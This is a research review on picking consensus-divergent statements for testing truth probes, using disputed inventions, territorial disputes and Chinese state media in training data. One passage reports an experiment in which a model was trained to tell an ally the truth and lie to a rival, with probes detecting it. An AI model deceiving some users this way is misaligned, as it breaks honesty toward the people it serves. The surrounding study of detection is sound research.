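Disputes over inventions look like a good source of consensus-divergent items, because nations take opposite sides and English speakers may be wrong. Most people think the Italian Guglielmo Marconi invented radio, but Russians credit the physicist Alexander Popov, according to Linda Hall Library's *Alexander Popov* (2021). In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in twelve languages, and found that the models named Popov far more often in Russian. But they did not examine activations. The sentence "Popov invented the radio" also needs rewriting before it can be used to test a probe.

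### How often models name each claimant

For each dispute, Guey and colleagues wrote an open question, such as "Who invented the radio?", and questions that offer two names and ask which is right, with the names in both orders. With translations into eight other European languages, Hindi, Korean and Chinese, they had 1,380 prompts. In June 2026 they sent each prompt five times to eleven models, five from Chinese developers, five from American ones and one from Mistral. Two of the eleven models then coded which claimants each of the 75,896 usable answers named, but the analysis never used a model's coding of its own answers. Where both models coded an answer, they agreed on 98.4 percent of these decisions.

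For the main comparison, Guey and colleagues assigned each claimant the main language of the nation most identified with the claim. They assigned Italian to Antonio Meucci, a claimant to the telephone, although he worked in the United States. The table gives the share of answers that name each claimant when the question is asked in the assigned language and in the other eleven.

| Claimant and dispute | Associated language | Named in that language | Named in the other eleven |
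|---|---|---|---|
| Popov, radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng, movable-type printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont, airplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Reis, telephone | German | 65% | 51% |
| Meucci, telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Paulescu, insulin | Romanian | 68% | 69% |
| Marconi, radio | Italian | 100% | 98% |
| Wright brothers, airplane | English | 99% | 98% |
| Newton, calculus | English | 100% | 100% |

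Guey and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 49 main claimants, controlling for factors such as answer length and question form. Asking in a claimant's own language multiplied the odds of naming that person by 1.80 (95 percent confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43), which would raise a 50 percent chance to 64 percent.

The gain was larger for claimants whose nations commemorate them with holidays, stamps, statues and the like. But commemoration can't explain all of it, because Guey and colleagues count no such honours for Choe Yun-ui, the Korean claimant to movable type, and he still gains 11 points in Korean. The size of a claimant's Wikipedia article in each language also explained little of the effect.

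Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) served as a negative control. Its three claimants are all associated with English, so rivalry between language communities should not affect how often they are named. English answers still named them 2 to 4 points more often than answers in other languages did. Guey and colleagues describe this as little or no effect, but the confidence interval for one claimant, Peter Mansfield, runs from 2 to 5 points, which excludes zero. A gain of a few points can apparently arise without any national dispute, so Meucci's 6-point gain is weak evidence, though Popov's 37-point gain is far too large to explain that way.

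The gaps would probably be wider if fewer of the questions had supplied names. Judging by the response counts, 14 of the 15 radio questions in each language offered two people to choose from, and 84 to 91 percent of the time, models mentioned a person the question had named. On the open questions alone, the odds ratio rises from 1.80 to 3.01.

### Naming a claimant is not endorsing the claim

An answer that reads "some Russians credit Popov, but Marconi built the first working system" counts as naming Popov. A model could therefore name Popov in 85 percent of its Russian answers and still favour Marconi in every one. Only 4.6 percent of answers presented a single claimant as settled fact, while 34.9 percent favoured one person but mentioned a rival or a dispute, and 60.5 percent treated the question as open.

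Only 0.8 percent of the radio answers, about 80 of 9,900, gave one name as settled fact. Even if all 80 were in Russian and named Popov, they would make up less than a tenth of the Russian answers. In Russian, the models were adding Popov to the story rather than replacing Marconi with him. This may be no more than a sensible guess about what a Russian reader wants to hear.

These results therefore leave b, the coefficient on local consensus, unknown for any probe. Mallen and colleagues' middle-layer probes mostly still matched the correct answer when their models gave a wrong one, so a model's text can change while the probe's score stays the same. Conversely, a model might write the same balanced paragraph in every language while a probe rates "Popov invented the radio" higher in Russian.

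Guey and colleagues concede another problem. Since no prompt asked for a particular language, the models replied in the language of the question 99.2 percent of the time. A model might name Popov because the question is in Russian, or because a model writing in Russian tends to continue with names common in Russian text. To separate these explanations, they propose fixing the language of the answer and varying only that of the question. For example, a researcher could ask the question in both Russian and English but request an English answer each time. If Popov still came up more often after the Russian question, the language of the question would have its own effect. If the gap disappeared, the language of the answer would be the likelier cause.

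This is less of a problem for a probe, which reads the activation at the end of the statement, before the model has written anything. It does affect the read-out, which takes the model's answer from its output probabilities. If we compare the probability of "true" after an English prompt with that of "верно" after a Russian one, we change the language of both the question and the answer, as Guey and colleagues did.

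### Claimants whom every answer names

Several of the best-known disputes are useless for this comparison. Bell, Newton and the Wright brothers appear in 98 to 100 percent of answers in every language, and so do some figures from outside the English-speaking world, including Marconi, Karl Benz, Dmitri Mendeleev and Gottfried Leibniz. Part of the problem is that even a strong effect of language would be hard to see at such high rates. The odds ratio that raises a claimant from 50 to 64 percent raises one at 98 percent only to 98.9.

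Opinion could still differ between languages even where the difference here is zero. Newton and Leibniz, rivals for the same discovery, are both at 100 percent because nearly every answer about calculus describes their quarrel. A model could lean towards Leibniz in German and Newton in English without changing either figure. A forced choice between them or a probe might reveal this.

If opinion really is the same in two languages, it can't make the scores differ, however large b is, so a better measure won't help.

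### What counts as inventing the radio

Popov has the largest gain in the study, so the radio dispute is the natural place to look for items. But whether he invented the radio depends on what "radio" means, as Gazeta.ru's *Наш Попов или их Маркони?* (2026) ("Our Popov or their Marconi?") explains. The German physicist Heinrich Hertz sent radio waves between two devices in the late 1880s, but the receiver gave only a faint spark, visible in a dark room. Later receivers used a coherer, a tube of metal filings that starts to conduct when a radio wave arrives and needs a tap before it can detect the next one. In the receiver Popov demonstrated on 7 May 1895, the hammer of the bell that announced a signal also tapped the tube. Popov saw the receiver mainly as a lightning detector and left long-distance signalling for the future. Marconi set out to build a communication system, so Gazeta.ru gives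 him priority if "radio" means a usable transmitter and receiver.

Other assessments have used different standards. *Russian disagreements about A.S. Popov's priority in the radio invention* (Borisova, 2019) describes how a commission of Russian physicists recognised Popov in 1909 as an inventor of wireless telegraphy. The commission added that when several people independently realise the same idea, each deserves the title. *Did Aleksandr Popov Invent Radio?*, an article from about 1960 that the US National Security Agency has since released, concludes that neither Popov nor Marconi did. The Russian booklet *Александр Степанович Попов* (2025) calls Popov the first person to invent a system for sending signals by electromagnetic waves.

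These sources mostly agree about who built what, yet they support all four combinations of true and false for the claims "Popov invented the radio" and "Marconi invented the radio". Both claims can be true under the commission's standard, and both are false according to the American article. The booklet supports only the claim about Popov, and Gazeta.ru's preferred definition supports only the one about Marconi.

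The vagueness also makes the comparison between languages less reliable. Borisova defends Popov's priority in a particular circuit and says nobody abroad disputes it. An English speaker who credits Marconi may instead be thinking of a system that carried messages. If the two communities use "invented the radio" in these different senses, a faithful translation can still change the claim, and even a perfect truth probe would give the sentence different scores in the two languages.

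No one seems to have measured how many people hold each view. Guey and colleagues counted commemorations because they considered public opinion unmeasurable. A national holiday is a poor substitute for a survey, especially when the state has promoted the claim. Borisova reports that the Russian state recognises Popov's priority but that Russians have argued about it for over a century. In 1908 a Russian military engineer called the claim an "old patriotic fairy tale".

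### Rewriting the dispute as checkable statements

The remedy is to replace "invented" with particular actions and dates, as in "Popov first demonstrated a device for detecting radio waves before Marconi first applied for a patent on wireless telegraphy." This is true, because Popov's demonstration was in May 1895 and Marconi's application was in June 1896. Replacing "before" with "after" gives a false statement on the same subject. The sentence needs "first demonstrated" because Popov gave further demonstrations later, so "Popov demonstrated" would be true with either "before" or "after". It avoids "radio receiver" because that term is open to dispute, since St Petersburg had no transmitting stations for the device to receive. In Russian the sentence becomes "Попов впервые продемонстрировал прибор для обнаружения радиоволн раньше, чем Маркони впервые подал заявку на патент на беспроволочный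 телеграф", and replacing раньше with позже makes it false.

Comparing two events also avoids a problem with dates. Russia still used the Julian calendar in 1895, so Russian sources often date the demonstration to 25 April. A model that had learned one date could classify a statement giving only the other as false.

The table applies the same method to other parts of the dispute.

| Statement | Truth label | Where people might disagree |
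|---|---|---|
| Popov first demonstrated a detector before Marconi first applied for a patent | True | English speakers may assume that Marconi came first |
| Oliver Lodge's receiver had an automatic tapper before Popov's did | True | Some Soviet accounts imply that Popov's was the first |
| Admiral Makarov attended Popov's demonstration in May 1895 | False | A Soviet stamp shows him there |
| Marconi sent a wireless signal before Popov's demonstration in May 1895 | None | Accounts of Marconi's early experiments conflict |
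| Popov sent the words "Heinrich Hertz" by radio in March 1896 | None | Russian institutions treat it as fact, but the evidence is weak |

The statement about Lodge, a British physicist, is unusually well supported because sources on both sides accept it. *Did Aleksandr Popov Invent Radio?* says the receiver Lodge showed in 1894 had an automatic tapper. Konstantinova and Zolotinkina argue for Popov in *Alexander Popov*, but they quote a 1908 letter in which Lodge recalls using a hammer driven by clockwork or another mechanism. Lodge credits Popov with the narrower step of making the signal itself trigger the tap. The label for the Makarov statement comes from Frolova and Vasilyeva's *А. С. Попов на отечественных почтовых марках*, a study of Popov on Soviet and Russian stamps by staff of the Popov museum in St Petersburg. They point out that Admiral Makarov, whom a 1989 stamp shows at the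 demonstration, wasn't in the city that day.

Even a precisely worded statement can't be labelled true or false where the historical record is unclear. Gazeta.ru says Marconi rang a bell across a room by wireless in December 1894, while Europhysics News (1997) dates the start of his experiments in sending messages to early summer 1895. Popov's demonstration falls between the two. Sources also disagree about the "Heinrich Hertz" message. History.ru's *Сигнал принят! Первая в мире радиограмма*, written for schools, presents a transmission of March 1896 as the world's first radiogram, and Piter.tv's *Петербург отмечает 130-летие со дня первой в истории радиограммы* reports that St Petersburg celebrated its 130th anniversary this year. Linda Hall Library considers the claim unverifiable because the navy kept the experiment secret for years. Scientific Russia's *В 1859 году родился русский физик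 Александр Попов* dates Popov's first radiogram with those words to December 1897. Whether it was the world's first is also disputed, since Rowlands (1994), in *Oliver Lodge and the Invention of Radio*, credits Lodge with the first public transmission in Morse code. A researcher should leave both unlabelled statements out of the test.

The three labelled statements have the opposite weakness, because rewriting removes much of the national disagreement along with the vagueness. A Russian and an Italian historian can accept every date and still disagree about who deserves the credit. Ordinary people in different countries may still assume different things about who came first. An English speaker who has heard only of Marconi will probably guess that he did, while Russia celebrates Radio Day on the anniversary of Popov's demonstration. If so, English speakers would tend to reject the first statement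 even though it is true, and this is the kind of item that separates truth from pooled consensus. Finding out would take a survey, and many English speakers might have no opinion. The statements about Lodge's tapper and Makarov are probably too obscure for people in either country to have firm beliefs about them.

A model may also know less about Popov in English. One control for this is the statement that a radio message in 1900 sent the icebreaker Yermak to rescue fishermen from drifting ice in the Gulf of Finland. Russian and American accounts of Popov's work both describe the rescue, and English speakers have no rival story about it. If a probe's score drops as much from Russian to English for this statement as it does for the statement about Popov and Marconi, ignorance is enough to explain both drops. A larger drop for Popov and Marconi would suggest that opinion also affects the score.

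Printing may be a better test case than radio. Bi Sheng worked about four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, so "Bi Sheng printed with movable type before Gutenberg did" is true on any reasonable definition. Models name Bi Sheng in 79 percent of answers in languages other than Chinese, while they name Popov in 48 percent of answers in languages other than Russian, so they are less likely to lack the fact about Bi Sheng. Again, we don't have data on what share of people in each country believe the claim.

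## Territorial disputes and contested history: claims without an agreed truth label

Countries that dispute a piece of land often speak different languages, and each public tends to take its own country's side. Territorial disputes should therefore supply the difference in belief that nobody has measured for Popov and Marconi, but they often lack a truth label. "Crimea belongs to Russia" isn't true or false in the way that "Popov first demonstrated a detector before Marconi first applied for a patent" is. Since 2023, researchers have asked models many such questions in several languages. The answers often change with the language, but they are hard to score, which limits the contested claims a researcher could use to test a truth probe.

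### Asking who owns 251 territories

*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduced BorderLines, a dataset covering 251 territories that at least two countries claim. The list comes from the May 2023 version of an English Wikipedia article, which also names the country that controls each territory, if exactly one does. A typical question is "Is Ceuta a territory of A) Spain or B) Morocco?" Li and colleagues wrote each question in English and the claimants' languages, for a total of 726 questions in 49 languages. They machine-translated an empty template, "Is XX a territory of YY or ZZ?", once for each language and then filled in separately translated names, so the translation software could not adapt its wording to the dispute.

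Suppose a model asked about Ceuta answers "Spain" in Spanish and English but "Morocco" in Arabic. Only one of the three pairs of answers matches, so its consistency score for Ceuta is 33 out of 100. Li and colleagues also score geopolitical bias. They compare how often a model names the controlling country in that country's language and in the rival claimants' languages, then divide the gap by the lower figure. GPT-4 did so 76.9 and 63.2 percent of the time, a bias of 21.6 percent. For the smallest version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, the figures were 67.7 and 31.2 percent, a bias of 115 percent. GPT-4's average consistency was 70.8, compared with 43.5 for random guessing. Its consistency was only 65.6 on the 90 territories with no single controller, which the bias score leaves out.

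The bias score counts the country in control of a territory as the correct answer, but the questions are about whose territory it is, and the instructions to GPT-4 use the word "owns". For Crimea, GPT-4 chose Russia when answering in Russian and added that the international community doesn't recognise the annexation. In Ukrainian, it chose Ukraine and added that Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014. The two answers report the same facts and differ only in which fact determines whose territory it is.

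Telling GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper cut its bias from 21.6 to 10.2 percent, and it then chose Ukraine in both languages. Li and colleagues credit the neutral persona, but the same prompt also told GPT-4 to follow the territory's internationally recognised status. That makes the question more precise, which may explain part of the improvement. But the prompt made GPT-4 less consistent on the Golan Heights, which it assigned to Israel in Hebrew and to Syria in Arabic. With the ordinary prompt, it had chosen Israel in both languages.

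### Giving the model something to read

In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave models Wikipedia passages along with each question in a 720-question version of BorderLines. Passages in the language of the question raised the consistency of Cohere's Command-R from 64.2 to 74.3. Passages from all the languages relevant to the dispute raised it to 78.7 and cut the bias from 28.7 to 5.9 percent. Passages in the question's language slightly lowered the consistency of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

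One variant used only passages in a different language from the question. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model then named the controlling country 63.7 percent of the time when asked in that country's language and 70.0 percent when asked in its rivals' languages, reversing the usual bias. The content of the passages evidently mattered more than the language of the question, at least when the model was given passages. This fits the idea that a model's answers differ between languages because its training text does.

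The Spratly Islands, in the South China Sea, have six claimants, several of which hold some of the islands. Without passages in the prompt, GPT-4o assigned the islands to Vietnam in English, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese, and to the People's Republic of China in simplified and traditional Chinese. With English passages only, it chose Vietnam in every language. When the prompt also asked for an explanation with citations, the answers differed again. One English passage only lists the province or city to which each claimant assigns the islands, yet an answer favouring Vietnam and another favouring China both cited it. Because the question requires naming a single owner, none of these answers could be correct.

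Answers that are consistent across languages aren't necessarily correct. When given no passages, GPT-4o assigned Crimea to Ukraine in English, Russian and Ukrainian, while its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, assigned it to Russia in all three.

A model's training can also outweigh the prompt language. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, Kim and Kim (2025) asked five models about four East Asian disputes in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. Three of the disputes involve Korea. When asked for a verdict on these three, the Korean model Bllossom took Korea's side in 7 of 9 answers each in Korean, Chinese and Japanese, and in 8 of 9 in English. A model that follows the pooled consensus of mostly Korean training text would be expected to answer this way, but 36 answers is a small sample and the other models showed weaker patterns. When asked open-ended questions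 about the same three disputes, Bllossom took no side in 10 of 12 answers.

### Romanian history and current politics

*A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran, 2025) tested 13 models on 14 statements in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. The models had to answer yes or no, then rate their agreement from 1 to 10, and finally write an essay. Cocu and colleagues ran the whole set four times with the same settings. A model gave the same yes-or-no answer all four times in 75 percent of cases in English and Hungarian, 78 percent in Romanian and 81 percent in Russian. Because the answer to an identical prompt changed in up to a quarter of cases, a single difference between two languages may be chance.

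Some differences between languages are large. Cocu and colleagues scored how closely the answers in each language matched the majority answer across all models and languages, with 1 meaning full agreement. Answers in Russian scored 0.15 on the statement that the early contributions of Romania's communist leader Nicolae Ceaușescu to people's welfare were irrefutable. Answers in Hungarian scored 0.38 on the statement that Transylvania, which passed from Hungary to Romania after the First World War, had a predominantly Romanian population in 1918. In contrast, answers in all four languages agreed almost perfectly that Romania's wartime Antonescu regime was responsible for crimes committed during the Holocaust.

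Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 24 current political issues in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*. They asked about 18 of the issues in local languages, using three wordings in each language and taking the majority answer. Seven issues involved two languages, and seven models could answer the translated prompts, which gave 49 combinations of model and issue. The models reversed their position between the two languages in 18 of these combinations (36.7 percent). For example, GPT-4o mini sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and with Turkey when asked in Turkish.

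Rewording the question explains some of this, but probably not most of it. In English, at least one of the three wordings reversed the answer in 24 of the same seven models' 168 combinations (14 percent). Translation errors may explain some of the rest. The Russian version of the question about the war in Ukraine asks roughly which side "came forward" instead of which side is justified. Not every issue was sensitive to language. Six of the seven models assigned Crimea to Ukraine under every prompting method, so the split in GPT-4's answers in 2023 isn't typical of later models.

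*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) is the widest survey of languages so far. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in 112 languages. Each language's score was the average rating for the pro-Russian statements minus the average for the pro-Ukrainian ones. The scores were −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin, so the models favoured Ukraine in all four languages but by different amounts. Across 35 countries, the score for a country's languages correlated at 0.57 with the share of people who viewed Russia favourably, which is evidence that local opinion, or something related to it, influences the answers. The score closest to zero was −27.3, in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Chupilkin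 points to Russia's military ties there, but a model that understands a language poorly may also give less decided ratings.

These studies all measure models' answers, which can differ between languages whether or not the truth direction changes. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares English and Swahili, considers whether a model represents the same concept separately in each language or has one shared representation that it puts into words differently. Its results from the intermediate layers of a small Qwen model suggest separate representations. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) favours a shared one, because switching among 14 languages shifted models' positions on a political map but usually preserved the arrangement of different ideologies. Probes on contested claims could help decide between these explanations if the claims had suitable labels.

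### Four kinds of contested claim

Cocu and colleagues consulted a historian to make sure their statements could ultimately have an answer. Yet their list includes both the make-up of Transylvania's population in 1918 and whether the Treaty of Trianon, which confirmed that Hungary had lost the region, was an injustice to Hungarians. A count can settle the first question but not the second. There are at least four kinds of contested claims, and only some can have a truth label.

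**Some disputes are about facts that a state denies**, such as whether a particular airstrike killed anyone. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2024) asked GPT-3.5 about Israeli airstrikes in Gaza and Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets, taken from an academic database of violent events. The model's estimates of deaths were 34 percent lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked. It was also more likely to deny in the attacker's language that the strike had happened. Claims about such attacks can have firm truth labels even though governments have reasons to deny or play them down. However, a model may know less about a strike in a language whose press hardly covered it.

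Some contested historical claims are open empirical questions. One example is the claim that the population of Dacia, in what is now Romania, and its language survived there after the Roman emperor Aurelian withdrew. The claim is either true or false, but the surviving evidence leaves room for dispute, and nobody knows enough to label it.

"Crimea belongs to Ukraine" can mean that Ukraine controls Crimea, that other states recognise it as Ukrainian, or that Ukraine has the better legal or moral right to it. The first is false, and the second is true of most governments. The third depends on what gives a state a right to land, such as treaties, history or the wishes of the residents. The sentence has no neutral truth value until the speaker chooses one of these meanings, and the two sides often disagree about which to choose.

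Some disputes are over a word. Alali and colleagues asked nine models whether "the Persian Gulf" is the correct description of the water between Iran and the Arabian Peninsula, and eight answered yes. Iran and its Arab neighbours agree where the water is but disagree about its name, so no further fact about the water would make that answer right. The dispute over who invented the radio is also partly over a word.

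### What to do about the label

A researcher who wants to use contested claims has five main options.

| Policy | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the claim | Leave out "Crimea belongs to Russia" | Removes claims on which communities differ most |
| Split it | "Russia administers Crimea" (true); "Crimea rightfully belongs to Russia" (no label) | Both publics may accept the factual half |
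| Attribute it | "Russia claims Crimea" (true) | Both publics probably accept this too |
| Adopt a finding | Use the verdict of a court or an expert body | The verdict may be narrower than the claim |
| Add a third label | "Disputed" | Combines claims that are disputed for different reasons |

Dropping a claim is reasonable when the dispute is about a word, but it is harder to decide what to drop when the dispute is about territory. Li and colleagues compared Wikipedia's lists from 2021 and 2023 and found that 21 of the 181 territories on both had different entries for the controller. In every case, one version named a country and the other named none, because an editor had changed the entry. Whether a territory counted towards the bias score could therefore depend on when somebody downloaded the page.

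Splitting a contested claim into parts or attributing it to those who make it produces secure labels but tends to remove the disagreement. Russians and Ukrainians both know who administers Crimea and who claims it, so statements about these facts are no use for estimating b, the coefficient on local consensus.

Another form of attribution keeps the disagreement. The researcher leaves the sentence unchanged and records which side it supports, as Chupilkin does. Without truth labels, the researcher can't estimate a, the coefficient on truth, but could still estimate b from a survey of belief in each community, provided that the translation doesn't change the sense of a phrase such as "belongs to".

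Even deciding which side a text supports can be difficult. In the retrieval study, Li and colleagues told annotators that "Ceuta is a Moroccan city under Spanish sovereignty" supports Spain, although a Moroccan reader might emphasise the first half. They also used GPT-4o as an annotator. Its agreement with human annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.76 on whether a passage was relevant to the dispute but only 0.26 on which side the passage took.

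Court and expert findings work best for facts that a state denies and are less useful for sovereignty. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled for the Philippines against China in a case about the South China Sea, but the ruling covered rights at sea, not ownership of the Spratly Islands, and China rejected it. For numbers, an expert estimate can be a range. The database that Steinert and Kazenwadel used gives a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths for each event. "At least 20 people died" could then be labelled true if the low estimate is 20 or more, false if the high estimate is below 20, and otherwise left unlabelled. But according to *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024), the three estimates are identical for 76 percent of the events because only one figure from a trusted source is available. Identical estimates may therefore reflect a lack of sources rather than certainty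 about the death toll.

A third label avoids forcing claims into "true" or "false", and fact-checkers often need one. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) reports that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact rated 49 percent of 21,102 claims "mostly true", "half true" or "mostly false". But the claims in the middle have little in common, which is a problem for a probe. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) separates "half true" from "not enough information", and neither label fits a moral claim. A probe score halfway between true and false could mean that the claim is half true, that there isn't enough evidence to judge it, that it is a moral claim, or that the model lacks the relevant information.

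The contested claims useful for estimating a are therefore mostly facts that a state denies, with labels from independent findings. Claims about rightful ownership can still help to estimate b.

### When the labeller's community supplies the truth

One objection is that someone has to decide which findings count as independent, and most researchers who build these datasets read the same newspapers and encyclopedias as the rest of their community. If they label a claim "true" because everyone they trust believes it, a high score shows only that the probe agrees with their community. The choice of claims can also reflect one community. BorderLines takes its list from English Wikipedia, and *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia* (2013) found that editors in different languages argue over different places, often close to home in the smaller editions. The objection is serious because a biased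 label set can make the wrong probe look better.

Suppose a researcher from community A labels 100 statements. Everybody agrees, correctly, on 90 of them. Of the ten disputed statements, five are true and five are false, and the majority in A is right about three of the true ones and three of the false ones. The researcher follows that majority, so four of the 100 labels are wrong. Suppose also that one probe matches the majority opinion in A perfectly and another matches the truth perfectly.

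| Probe and statements | Accuracy by the researcher's labels | Accuracy by correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus probe, all 100 | 100% | 96% |
| Truth probe, all 100 | 96% | 100% |
| Consensus probe, 10 disputed | 100% | 60% |
| Truth probe, 10 disputed | 60% | 100% |

The researcher would choose the consensus probe and count the truth probe's four correct answers as errors. Asking in more languages wouldn't expose the mistake if the consensus in A were also the pooled consensus.

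On the four mislabelled statements, the researcher's labels are the opposite of the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe's AUROCs against two opposite sets of labels always add up to one, so the consensus probe's perfect 1 on these statements is a 0 against the truth. Jayabahu also produced this reversal in a real model, which learned to report a secret value, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally, where the true value and the required answer coincide, had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth in conversations with the rival, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with correct labels, reached 1.000 for truth. That remedy needs correct labels for the cases where truth and the competing explanation differ, and those are the cases a biased label set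 gets wrong.

But some evidence doesn't depend on what the labeller's community thinks. Evidence that goes against its source's interest is especially strong. Hungary's own census of 1910 found more native speakers of Romanian than of Hungarian in Transylvania, so a researcher can label that claim true without relying on Romanian historians. Biased sources can also be informative when the direction of their bias is known. *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases* combines reports from both sides of the war in Ukraine in a statistical model that corrects for such biases. It concludes that each side probably overestimates the other's personnel losses, that Russian sources underestimate their own, and that Russia has lost more personnel than Ukraine.

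This reply works for facts but not for rightful ownership, and it doesn't stop researchers from choosing mainly facts that embarrass other countries. A partial safeguard is to have people from both communities propose claims and label them separately, citing their evidence, and to keep only the claims on which their labels match. The most valuable claims would be those on which experts from both communities agree but the two publics don't. The census claim about Transylvania may be one, since the models' answers in Hungarian departed from the majority on a similar statement. A researcher would first have to find out what Hungarians and Romanians believe about it.

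## Answers about China in Chinese and English: state media and censorship

A model can answer a political question differently in two languages because it learned from different text in each. It can also give a false answer, or none, because its developer trained it to avoid the subject. Researchers have found evidence of both causes with questions about China, and the difference matters for a truth probe. If a model learned a local claim from its training text, it may represent that claim as true in its activations. A model that learned the facts first and was later trained to withhold them may still represent the claim as false, even if its answers don't show this.

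### State-scripted news in the training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for the first cause in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a set of six studies that Nature published in May. They started with two collections of Chinese news that they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They then searched for this material in CulturaX, an open training dataset made from web pages. They counted a page as a match if its five-word sequences overlapped with those of an article by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold and judged that 86 and 95 percent of them involved copying.

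About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64 percent) matched, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the text had spread to other parts of the web.

Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models' answers. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the training data included such text, though not of how much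 it included. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports that newer models complete the phrases more often, but the researchers prompted those models differently, which may explain some of the increase.

The share of state media in training text varies greatly between languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, another open training corpus. State media supply 17.8 percent of FineWeb's pages in Uyghur, 7.8 percent in Belarusian, 1.0 percent in Russian and 0.2 percent in Chinese. The paper counts independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, so a high share doesn't always mean government control. In Norwegian Nynorsk, the share is 7.7 percent, and none of it comes from controlled outlets.

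The Chinese figure is much lower than 1.64 percent at least partly because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, not copies elsewhere. Estimating how often a model has seen an official claim requires searching for its text on all sites.

English text contains foreign governments' claims too, so it is an imperfect record of what English speakers think. Russian outlets supply 8.3 million of the dataset's English pages, more than outlets from any other country except the United States. State media make up only about 0.2 percent of English pages, but the share of that material from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to independent publishers blocking web crawlers.

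### How scripted news changes a model's answers

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text affects answers by further training the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on Chinese documents. They trained one copy on government-scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third on ordinary web pages. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of the original model. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction.

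When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, as did the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages, but the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. The scripted news had the strongest effect in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. The effect carried over to Traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with Simplified Chinese, and also to English. A claim common in one language can therefore affect answers in another, which would make the answers in the two languages differ less than a survey of the two publics suggests.

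The experiment shows that this mechanism can work, but probably exaggerates its strength, because the Chinese articles came last in training and recent text tends to have more influence. The same setup would also be a good test of truth probes. Marks and Tegmark used undisputed facts to find a truth direction in the LLaMA-2 model of the same size. A researcher could find that direction again and track how it scores a false claim from the scripted articles as training proceeds. If the score rose as the model's answers increasingly agreed with the claim, the new text would have changed the probe's output as well as the answers. The claim would need a clear truth label, which "China is a democracy" lacks.

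Commercial models show the pattern expected from the experiment. In November 2023, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language, without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. For questions about China, the assistants rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance. In larger tests in 2024, with a language model as the judge, the figures for questions about China were 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84.0 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude Opus. Results were similar for questions that real users had asked.

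In early 2025, the same researchers extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the country's leaders and institutions more favourably in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly less favourable in the local one. The trend did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China, so it isn't just that some languages produce more positive prose. The link with press freedom is still a correlation, and countries with unfree media differ from others in many ways.

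Developers had largely retired these models by the time the paper came out, so the researchers repeated the work on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in their *Model Audit*. All nine answer more favourably about China in Chinese than in English. The difference is small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, whose Chinese answer was rated more favourable in 59 percent of the comparisons. But even in English, it describes China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", an official slogan. The companion *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares different models in the same language, ranks it as the most favourable to China in both languages.

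Comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese and English answers misses most of their slant, which illustrates why stable scores across languages are weak evidence of truth.

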